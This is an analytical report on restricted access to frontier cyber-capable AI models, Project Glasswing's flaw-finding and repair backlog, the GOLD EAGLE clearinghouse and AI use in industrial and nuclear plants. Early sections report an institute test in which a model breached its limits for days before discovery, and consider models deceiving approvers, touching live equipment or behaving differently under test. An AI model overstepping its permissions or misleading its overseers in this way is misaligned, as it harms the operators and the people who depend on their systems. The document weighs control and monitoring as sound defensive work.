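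The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are. They were also talking about models that no outside defender has, so their fears are only indirect evidence about Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber. But a named researcher shares the concern. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that nobody can yet align such models dependably, and that current methods merely "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

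One proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies that develop them. This would be the most extreme form of reserved access, since the developer would be the only user, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who distrust the models themselves. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases. AISI also warns that capable agents can cause harm in internal research or other privileged settings, which presumably include a vetted defender's network.

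### A model on a power company's network

A power company might ask Mythos 5 to find out whether an intruder could get from its office computers to its control room. The task is long and difficult, like the one in AISI's test. If the model gets stuck, it might turn to a supplier or an employee who never agreed to take part. It might also try an exploit on a working controller that it mistakes for a test copy. In July a person could read the malicious code and reject it, but a circuit breaker opens whenever it receives a valid command.

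Supporters of trusted access can reply that a power company doesn't need to trust the model, because it can limit what the model is able to do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) takes a similar approach to the institute's own work, holding that test environments must prevent harm even if a model misbehaves. The institute is tightening its control of internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. The company could adapt these measures by giving the model copies of its logs, settings and code on a computer with no connection to the plant, and letting an engineer decide on every change to the real equipment.

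This reply works well for reading logs, checking settings and scanning code, because the model can do this on copies. It works less well for an attack on live systems, where the model must be connected to the things it might damage. A company can do some of that work on a replica of its control system, but the replica may lack the forgotten cable or old password that would let an intruder in. The objection based on the models' conduct is therefore strongest against Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, which exists partly for authorised attacks on critical infrastructure.

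Human approval is also difficult, because the engineer has to judge a plan from a model that may have more hacking knowledge than anyone at the company and may give a plausible but false reason why a target is safe to attack. AISI's work includes testing such models, yet it discovered the July attack through general security monitoring, after the model had acted. The incident was contained within about an hour of discovery, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A small utility would probably take longer to notice.

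A company that refuses the model also takes a risk, since attackers may use a similar one against it. Using the model makes sense if it prevents more damage by attackers than it is likely to cause. Log analysis on an isolated computer easily meets that condition. Nobody has published the figures needed to judge whether an autonomous attack on a working grid would meet it.

### What each group would have to show

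To support their case, critics who want wider access would have to find organisations that were able to use a restricted model, didn't get it, and were then attacked through flaws that it would have found and public models missed. They would also have to show that wider access would have helped defenders more than attackers. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could provide some of this evidence by choosing among them by lottery and comparing how many serious flaws were repaired by those with and without access.

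Critics who distrust the models need evidence about conduct. The July test proved that a serious breach of limits is possible, but a power company needs to know how often breaches happen under the permissions it would set. Showing that the rate is low takes many clean runs. If a model does nothing wrong in *n* independent runs, the true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Even if Mythos 5 had behaved perfectly in all 43 of its runs, the rate could still have been as high as about 7%. Testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

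Even that calculation assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports mildly encouraging results. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and models that scored better in tests tended to do better in real use. Outsiders may soon be able to check such findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting employee-like access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

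A long record of good conduct could help show that Mythos is safe to run on a hospital's network, but not that Anthropic had chosen the right hospitals. That choice has to be judged on other evidence, such as a rise in attacks on excluded hospitals, which would not show that Mythos is safe.

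## Whether a head start leads to safer software

Early access makes software safer only if defenders use it to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. AI has made finding flaws much easier, but checking each report, writing a patch and getting users to install it still depend largely on people. In the first seven months of Project Glasswing, those steps fell far behind the discovery of flaws.

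### One flaw against all of them

A defender has to close every flaw an attacker might find, because the attacker needs only one usable flaw. But the defender owns the code and can change it, and early access lets the defender search for flaws before the attacker has a comparable model.

An illustrative calculation shows what repairs are worth. Suppose a program has *n* flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is then

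1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each flaw in a program, the chance of finding at least one is 63% with 100 flaws, 39% with 50, and about 10% with 10. Fixing the first 50 flaws lowers the risk by about 24 percentage points and fixing the next 40 lowers it by about 30, so a defender who stops halfway gets well under half of the benefit. If ten attackers search independently for the last 10 flaws, the chance that at least one of them finds one is again 63%.

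The calculation assumes that flaws are independent and equally hard to find. Suppose they are still independent, but the attacker has a 9% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the other 90. The average is still about 1%, and the attacker's overall chance is still about 64%. Repairing the ten easy flaws cuts that overall chance to 9%, while repairing fifty of the hard ones cuts it only to 63%. A count of repairs therefore means little unless one knows which flaws were repaired.

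Discoveries also tend to come together, because an attacker who obtains a capable model may find many flaws at once, while one without it may find none. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 1% chance of finding all 100 flaws and otherwise finds none. The risk that the attacker finds an unrepaired flaw is then only 1% before any repairs, but it is still 1% after the defender has repaired 99 of the flaws.

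The defender also benefits if both sides search with similar models. They will often find the same flaws, so each early repair removes a flaw that the attacker was unusually likely to find. There is some evidence of this overlap. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers used the same AI tools and reported the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

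The example also assumes that nobody adds flaws in the meantime. According to CSIS, some experts warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of its coding work. A company that uses AI to both write and check software could find many flaws without ending up with fewer.

### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that the project had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most of the roughly 50 partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

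Mozilla's results are the best evidence that a head start can work. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla could do this because it writes Firefox, employs people to repair it and can send the repairs to users automatically.

Anthropic's own search of open-source software has none of these advantages, because the people who maintain the code are outside the company and many are volunteers. It is also the only part of the project that outsiders can follow closely. The table combines figures from the company's May announcement with two sets of figures from its public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the dashboard's totals from the day after the announcement, and the later figures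 come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed | 1,752 (rated high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (from the same group) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model finds, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms do most of the checking. They try to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some candidates directly to maintainers without review, often at their request. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way, and it warns that these may include false alarms.

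Maintainers had repaired 12% of the candidates they had received, up from 6% in May. Their 629 repairs amount to less than 2% of all 37,966 candidates, but they have never seen most of those. Much of the delay comes before a report reaches them. Roughly 28,000 candidates had gone to neither a security firm nor a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates, of which only 1,862 had been reported. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

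The confirmed share, 94.2%, is also easy to misread. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code an attacker could hardly ever reach. The model is less reliable about severity than about whether a bug exists. Reviewers agreed that 91% of the 1,752 candidates Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May were real, but that only 62% were that severe. They had agreed with the model's ratings more often in the much smaller sample at launch.

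The partners' later results are larger and harder to check. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's open-source search added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released and that the data came from only 33 organisations. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

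These figures suggest that partners had patched about 7% of what they found. Todd points out in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the real share is probably higher. Even so, most partners did not publish a repair rate, though they had the most to gain from publishing a good one.

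### The dispute over the figures

The harshest outside assessment comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells help with ranking vulnerabilities. In September, his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 202 repairs. VulnCheck's later *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217. By these counts, maintainers completed 15 repairs in two months, while Anthropic's models produced almost 12,000 more candidate vulnerabilities.

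Garrity's number comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's 629 counts every reported flaw that Anthropic knows maintainers have fixed. The two numbers probably differ because Anthropic publishes the details of ledger entries only in stages. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's criticism with the dashboard and concluded that it is partly correct and partly based on a misreading. Cornelißen adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

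The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate if it describes the same bug as another of the company's own findings, so the rise shows that Anthropic had counted many bugs twice. Garrity took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but it is not evidence of that.

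His complaint about curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, is harder to answer. In October Anthropic launched a service that scans software and sends reports to maintainers who sign up, without a person checking each report first. Of 34 published reports about curl, its maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. They had not yet judged the other nine. One project is a small sample, and a bug can be real without being a security problem. But only six of the 25 reports the maintainers judged described vulnerabilities, so in the cost formula used earlier for bug hunting, each vulnerability required about four checks.

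Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs in May. Most reports were recent, it missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. Under the industry's usual rule, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. By late August, all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were at least 90 days old. Even if all 629 repairs known in November were for flaws in those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have been open. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and still misses some repairs.

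In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to hide unrepaired flaws, but less reason to leave out how many severe flaws each type of partner has repaired. Those figures would help outsiders judge the programme without helping an attacker.

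### How a backlog grows

A backlog grows whenever projects receive genuine findings faster than they complete repairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group of projects receives 200 genuine findings a week and completes 50 repairs. The backlog grows by 150 a week and reaches 1,800 after 12 weeks. If the findings then stopped, clearing it would take another 36 weeks. A better model that doubled the findings to 400 a week would leave 4,200 open after the same 12 weeks, because the projects would still complete only 50 repairs a week.

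The backlog matters less if the projects can tell which flaws are severe. If 20 of the 200 weekly findings are severe, a team that makes 50 repairs a week can fix all 20 as they arrive, along with 30 others. The backlog still reaches 1,800 after 12 weeks, but it consists of minor flaws. A team that repairs findings in random order would fix only about five severe flaws a week and would have 180 of them open after the same period. Ranking flaws correctly can therefore be more useful than finding additional ones.

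Real maintainers face something like this. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox was receiving about 70 messages a month, up from about nine. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the project's paid bug bounty in January because of worthless AI-generated reports. By spring the models had improved, and the problem became the number of good reports. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. According to Anthropic's May update, high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably excludes bugs nobody had patched.

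The same thing is happening across the industry. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* cites a forecast of 96,000 new entries for 2026 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws. VulnCheck had already counted 93,450 by 9 November, so the forecast was probably too low. CISA wants to make the entries more accurate, but the security consultant Cian Heasley told IT Pro that a larger and cleaner catalogue doesn't reduce anyone's patching backlog.

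Companies that repair their own code do better. Anthropic's Claude Security product helped business customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7. That is over three times the number that open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports. The comparison is rough because the flaws may differ a lot in severity, but it suggests that the benefit of a head start depends less on having the best model than on whether the person who finds a flaw can also fix it.

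### When a backlog becomes dangerous

A long list of unrepaired flaws becomes dangerous when attackers learn what is on it. Listing the flaws does not by itself make anyone less safe, because they already existed.

The simplest way a head start could make software less safe is through a leak. Someone who steals a list of 1,800 confirmed flaws, perhaps with instructions for reproducing each one, doesn't need a capable model to find them. Anthropic guards against this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of each finding in its ledger until the maintainer has had time to fix the flaw. But the full reports are still stored on computers at Anthropic, the security firms and the maintainers, and could leak from any of them.

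Accidents alone can end a head start. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two in one week of October. Details of a flaw called php2shell appeared on a public forum a day early, and somebody sent a batch of Linux kernel bugs to a public mailing list instead of the private one. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction of php2shell before a patch existed, and attackers began trying to exploit it before most administrators knew about the flaw. Nobody had yet shown that an attack could fully succeed, so the harm may have been small. Administrators used to have more time after such a leak, but Hackaday writes that AI tools have cut the gap between published details and a working exploit to hours.

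Patches can also reveal the flaws they fix. Mythos Preview, for example, built exploits from Firefox patches. Releasing a patch therefore endangers users who haven't installed it, at least for a while. Operators of industrial equipment often cannot install patches quickly, so a sudden wave of patches could increase their risk before reducing it.

Attackers can also find the flaw themselves. The duplicate reports Torvalds complained about came from well-meaning researchers, but an attacker with the same tools would probably find many of the same flaws and would not report them. A backlog therefore becomes more dangerous as comparable models spread, even if nobody leaks it, and defenders can tolerate a larger backlog if those models spread slowly.

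### Whether attack or defence has gained more

So far, attackers do not seem to exploit AI-discovered flaws unusually often, though one might expect them to if AI had already given them a large advantage. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which Todd reports is about the same rate as for flaws in general. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of those flaws, one in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and one in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program.

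At a rate of 1.3%, one would expect about six of the 442. The gap between two and six is small enough to be chance, and many of the flaws were published only recently, so attackers have had little time to use them. The figures are also consistent with two explanations. Defenders may have repaired the flaws before attackers got to them, which would be a success for early access. Or attackers may never have wanted to use them, in which case many of the repairs prevented no attacks. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws for "reachability, economics, access, and operational value".

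VulnCheck's count also starts from flaws that defenders discovered with AI, so it leaves out flaws that attackers discover with AI and keep secret. A head start is supposed to remove those secret flaws.

In autumn 2026, attackers combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets employees reach an office network from outside. The attack began before the flaws were disclosed. The security firm Volexity discovered the attackers already inside and told Ivanti. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA added two of the flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on a Friday and ordered civilian agencies to fix one by the following Monday and the other about two weeks later. By then patching was not enough, because the attackers had stolen credentials and could evade Ivanti's checking tool. Customers also had to search their networks for intruders.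 If Ivanti had found any flaw essential to the attack a few months earlier, an ordinary update might have prevented it.

Controlled experiments are also inconclusive. In the live contests mentioned earlier, AI attackers and AI defenders did about equally well once the defenders also had to keep their services running. In practice, Firefox shows how the same model can help both sides. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws, but it could also turn nearly half of a small set of published patches into attacks. Mozilla benefits more than attackers do because its updates reach users quickly. For software whose users update once a year, the same two abilities would favour the attacker.

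Whether a head start makes software safer seems to depend more on how fast repairs reach users than on which side has the better model. Products with an active maintainer and automatic updates get safer during a head start, while known problems accumulate in products without them.

### Paying for repairs and deciding their order

Most of CSIS's proposals concern the gap between finding vulnerabilities and repairing them. It wants Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, searches across government and civilian networks, and to pay for repairs by groups that cannot afford them, such as open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. Technology companies would contribute tools and expertise. An existing or new nonprofit could pool money and technical knowledge for open-source projects without taking away their independence.

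CSIS also proposes that companies in Glasswing and similar groups help agencies write minimum security requirements for business software. Six months later, the requirements would apply to everything the federal government buys and to its contractors. This could get large suppliers to act quickly, because they want federal contracts. It would have less effect on volunteers who give software away and have no contract to lose, so the direct funding matters more for open source.

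To decide what to repair first, defenders need to know what attackers actually do. CSIS proposes that CISA design a better system for tracking breaches and hand the routine data work to a new federally funded research centre, which would remove companies' names and publish trends every quarter. Such data would help with the problem in the illustrative example, where ten easy flaws accounted for nearly all of the risk. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, similarly told Todd that a flaw in an exposed critical system is far more urgent than the same flaw in a system that is effectively isolated.

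CSIS recommends that when the government discovers software flaws while reviewing new AI models, it keep none of them for its own spying. The government would give up little by doing this. CSIS reasons that Chinese models are close behind and would probably find the same flaws within months, so the government should use its lead to repair them. This argument is good for software that American organisations use widely, but weaker for a product that hardly anyone outside a foreign military uses, because repairing it would protect almost nobody in the United States.

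Private companies have also started to add repair capacity. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five initiatives that began within about two months, including Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation, and Lightwell, run by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Lightwell has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that Lightwell has repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries since June. Its engineers also adapt repairs to old versions of a program, so that a bank can fix a flaw without replacing working software. That addresses one cause of delay, but the most tailored service is for selected paying customers, who are unlikely to include a rural water company.

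### GOLD EAGLE

The federal government's main answer is a clearinghouse, a central office that collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and passes them to people who can make repairs. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form one in voluntary collaboration with AI developers and infrastructure operators, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The administration announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon.

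The White House (2026) said in its launch statement that GOLD EAGLE had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities from across industries and coordinating checks of scan results. It promised less duplicate scanning and clear instructions for defenders on what to patch first. It also described a system to receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before", but did not say how many had been received or patched.

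GOLD EAGLE builds on VINCE, an existing platform that the government operates with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, and the programme concentrates on open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 14 August CISA released software that takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says that a report that passes these checks opens a case in VINCE, where the usual private disclosure process continues. CISA presents the software as an addition to what companies already do.

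This design suits the problem Torvalds described. If ten researchers using the same model report the same kernel flaw to GOLD EAGLE, the maintainers should see one case and save the time they would have spent on the other nine. GOLD EAGLE could also tell two companies that they are about to scan the same code. It does much less about the shortage of people who write fixes. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could still help organisations decide what to patch first.

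GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* points out that GOLD EAGLE's success also depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Companies have reason to hesitate, because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be a target for attackers. At launch, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations. The order also requires the Treasury to consult the Pentagon through the director of the NSA, an agency that uses unrepaired flaws to spy on foreign networks. When GOLD EAGLE began, the main legal protections for companies that share such information, under a 2015 law, were due to expire on 30 September.

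A company that fears its report might leak or be used in an intelligence operation can bypass GOLD EAGLE and go directly to the software's maintainer. The clearinghouse could give such companies a reason to take part by publishing the number of reports at each stage, from receipt to completed repair, as Anthropic does for its open-source work, along with the typical time between stages. Without revealing any flaws, these figures would let companies see whether the clearinghouse speeds up repairs or only adds a step.

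## What power, water and nuclear plant operators can use

Mozilla can send users a fixed version of Firefox within days, but a power station may wait more than a year to install a fix, and some of its weaknesses have no fix. Plant operators therefore need different things from a capable model than software companies do, and often don't need the strongest one.

### Controllers that outlast their makers

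An office computer lasts perhaps five years, but a programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps or valves, may run for twenty or thirty. By then, its maker may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. The maker usually owns the firmware, the program built into the device, and the operator has only a compiled copy.

Many controllers also accept commands from anyone who can reach them. In Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still common, a basic message contains the address of a device, a code for the action and some data, such as a new speed for a pump, but nothing that proves who sent it. An attacker on the same network can therefore stop the pump with a valid message, without exploiting a software flaw. A model that searches code for mistakes doesn't help much here, because the controller is working as its designers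 intended. The operator has to keep intruders off the network, put a device that checks commands in front of the controller, or replace the equipment.

A security patch that makes a controller respond slightly late can shut down a turbine or leave a valve open too long. In draft guidance from 2022, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, advised plants not to apply a security measure that harms a safety function, for example by slowing a system's response. The plant should then protect the equipment in some other way.

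### One flaw in a pump controller

Suppose the controller for a cooling-water pump mishandles overlong messages in a way that would let an attacker run their own code on it.

A stronger model helps a great deal with the first step, finding the flaw, but mostly when the maker uses it. The maker has the source code and can have a model search it, as Mozilla did with Firefox. The operator can only have a model analyse the compiled firmware, which is harder and which the licence may forbid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), another draft guide, suggests that a maker that refuses to let a plant analyse its code could run the tests itself and give the plant an edited version of the results, or let the plant see more under a nondisclosure agreement.

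Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is dangerous. Trying an exploit on the working pump could cut off the cooling water, so the tester needs an identical controller on a workbench. A model can write the exploit, but the tester has to find a spare controller, which went out of production in 2009. The maker then writes and tests a patch. A model can draft the code and suggest tests, but engineers still have to check how the patched controller behaves with real pumps.

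When a manufacturer announces a flaw in a controller, each operator has to work out which of its controllers have it. Even a modest AI model can compare the notice with a plant's equipment lists, but those lists may be wrong. The NRC's 2022 draft describes staff walking through the plant and tracing every connection to and from a device to its endpoint.

Once operators know about the flaw, they can protect the controller before a patch exists. A firewall rule that drops overlong messages might be enough. A model can write the rule in seconds, but an engineer has to check that it won't block a long message that the plant sends only in an emergency.

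The patch itself usually waits for a planned shutdown. American reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months. If plants shut down every 18 months, and a stronger model cuts the time needed to find and fix the flaw from four months to one, the patch is ready three months sooner. But a plant installs it sooner only if a shutdown falls within those three months, as it would for one plant in six. That plant gets the patch 18 months earlier, and the other five get it no sooner than they would have without the stronger model.

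All six plants can still benefit from learning about the flaw earlier, because they can add the firewall rule sooner. For this kind of equipment, early warning and temporary protection may therefore matter more than a faster patch.

### Stronger models or better-separated networks

Some people argue that access programmes began with ordinary software and should now include equipment makers and operators. None of the eleven named founding partners of Project Glasswing mainly makes industrial controllers, though Anthropic's June expansion added power, water and hardware organisations. A maker may have sold the same controller to thousands of plants, so finding one flaw can protect all of them. Makers also have the manuals, source code and test equipment that could make up for the gap in training data that Mussington described.

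The opposing view is that operators gain more from segmentation, secure remote access and monitoring. Segmentation divides a network into zones, so that someone who breaks into the billing computers can't send commands to the pumps. This view fits the Modbus example, where an intruder needs only a connection, and the five infrastructure attacks that Ee and co-authors blamed on poor configuration.

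For a single operator with a limited budget, the case for segmentation and monitoring is stronger. These measures protect against stolen passwords and flaws that nobody has found yet. They also keep working after attackers obtain a better model, as long as they don't depend on software that the model can break.

That condition is a weakness, because firewalls and remote-access products have flaws too, as the attack on Ivanti's customers showed. An operator that relies on such products needs their makers to search them thoroughly for flaws, preferably with the best available model. So it makes sense to give strong models to the companies that make controllers and firewalls, and for operators to spend most of their own money on setting up their networks properly.

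Most operators buy their software, but a large operator such as a national grid company may have engineers who write its control software. Those engineers can use a strong model much as a software company would.

### AI agents on industrial targets

Some evidence suggests that AI can do specialised industrial security work. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an AI agent that ranked in the top ten of a 48-hour contest held by Dragos, an industrial security company. The contest is one of the largest of its kind and attracts skilled human teams. Contestants analysed compiled programs, malware and recordings of network traffic from industrial settings, and worked on threat intelligence.

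These are mostly tasks for investigating an attack, and a model can do them by examining files, without touching a working plant. The contest is therefore fairly good evidence that AI can help a plant's security team after an incident, but weak evidence about whether it can attack live equipment or operate it safely.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested attacks more directly, on a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the institute warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute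 later reported.

Both results matter for network segmentation. An attacker who starts on an office computer usually has to cross ordinary IT systems to reach a plant's controllers. In April that part of the route stopped the model, but a month later it sometimes didn't. Operators should probably assume that current models do better still. In the institute's April tests, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per run, so a well-funded attacker could also get further by spending more.

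But the simulated networks were easy targets because the model started inside, nobody was defending them, and it wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. A real operator with good monitoring might notice an intruder that makes thousands of noisy attempts. The tests show that a weakly protected path from an office to a plant is dangerous, but not whether good segmentation and monitoring would stop the same model. A useful next test would add those protections one at a time and measure how much each lowers the success rate.

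### The American rule for nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have taken separation further than most other plants. The main American rule, 10 CFR 73.54 (eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*), requires them to provide "high assurance" that their computers are protected against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat, the level of attack they are required to prepare for. The rule covers computers used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with supporting equipment whose failure would harm any of these. Plants must evaluate every change to these systems before making it.

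The NRC's 2022 draft guide describes one acceptable way to comply. A plant divides its computers into five levels and puts those that matter most to safety and security in the innermost, Level 4. Data may flow outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but never back. The guide's preferred way to enforce this is with hardware, such as a data diode, which has a transmitter on the inside and a receiver on the outside. An attacker on the outside can't send a command through it, however good their software is, because there is no return path.

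Attackers can still get around the diode through infected supplies, portable storage devices, wireless connections and people with physical access, according to the guide. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably reached its isolated target on a portable drive. A plant also has to carry updates past the diode, so under the guide, it should check each one for known malware and confirm that nobody has altered it on the way.

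The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version of this guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 2023. It draws on newer guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA recommends the same general design, in which plants assign computers to security levels according to the harm their failure could cause and group them into zones with guarded boundaries. Its guidance doesn't bind member states, but many regulators use it as a starting point.

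### An isolated reactor and a model on the internet

Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on servers outside the plant. Under the NRC's design, such a model can't send anything to a Level 4 computer. It could still analyse copies of logs and sensor readings that the plant sends out, and an engineer could read its advice and decide what to do. The engineer would have to evaluate any change to protected equipment under the ordinary rule. These steps lose much of the benefit of the model's speed, but they prevent a mistaken or manipulated model from moving a valve by itself.

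Sending data to an outside model creates a different problem, because the rule also protects the confidentiality of a plant's data and the developer may keep what the plant sends. Special legal restrictions also limit who may see some security details. A plant might therefore let the model read a manufacturer's published manual but not the plant's own network diagram. Without the diagram, the model's advice would be much less specific.

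A plant could instead run a smaller model on its own computers. No data would leave the site, but the plant would have to protect and assess the model like any other software. The NRC's 2026 draft guide mentions artificial intelligence, along with remote and autonomous operation, as new technologies that a plant's network design might support. It does not forbid them, but the plant would have to analyse how an attacker could misuse the affected functions and then examine the systems involved. The guide also suggests checking whether a security operations centre, which watches a plant's systems for attacks, would itself give attackers a way in. A model connected to those systems would raise much the same question.

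AI may be easiest to use at the equipment maker, before delivery. Under the draft guide, suppliers should harden devices for the most critical systems by removing or locking down features an attacker could use, and plants should verify this on arrival. A maker can use Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber to harden devices on its own premises, without connecting either model to a reactor.

### A narrower rule for newer plants

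Some plants can choose a less demanding cybersecurity rule. *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, published in the eCFR, lets plants licensed under a newer framework, Part 53, match their protection to the harm a cyberattack could cause. They must provide "reasonable assurance" against attacks that could lead to a radioactive release above set doses or disable the computers needed for physical security. A small reactor that could not release that much radiation under any attack might need to protect far fewer computers.

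The nuclear industry has wanted something like this for years. In 2014 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to narrow the older rule to equipment such as computers that could directly cause core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The commission refused, according to its *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The commission's 2026 draft guide would extend the consequence-based option to plants with older types of licence.

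The draft accompanies a much larger proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), to replace many detailed security rules with performance standards. The NRC estimates that the changes, most of which have nothing to do with computers, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the proposal would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let owners greatly weaken their protection against terrorists to save money.

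A narrower rule would make AI tools easier to adopt, because a plant could connect more of its computers to an outside service without the strictest isolation. It would also expose more computers to attack. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how well plants judge which computers could contribute to an accident, and on whether inspectors can spot their mistakes.

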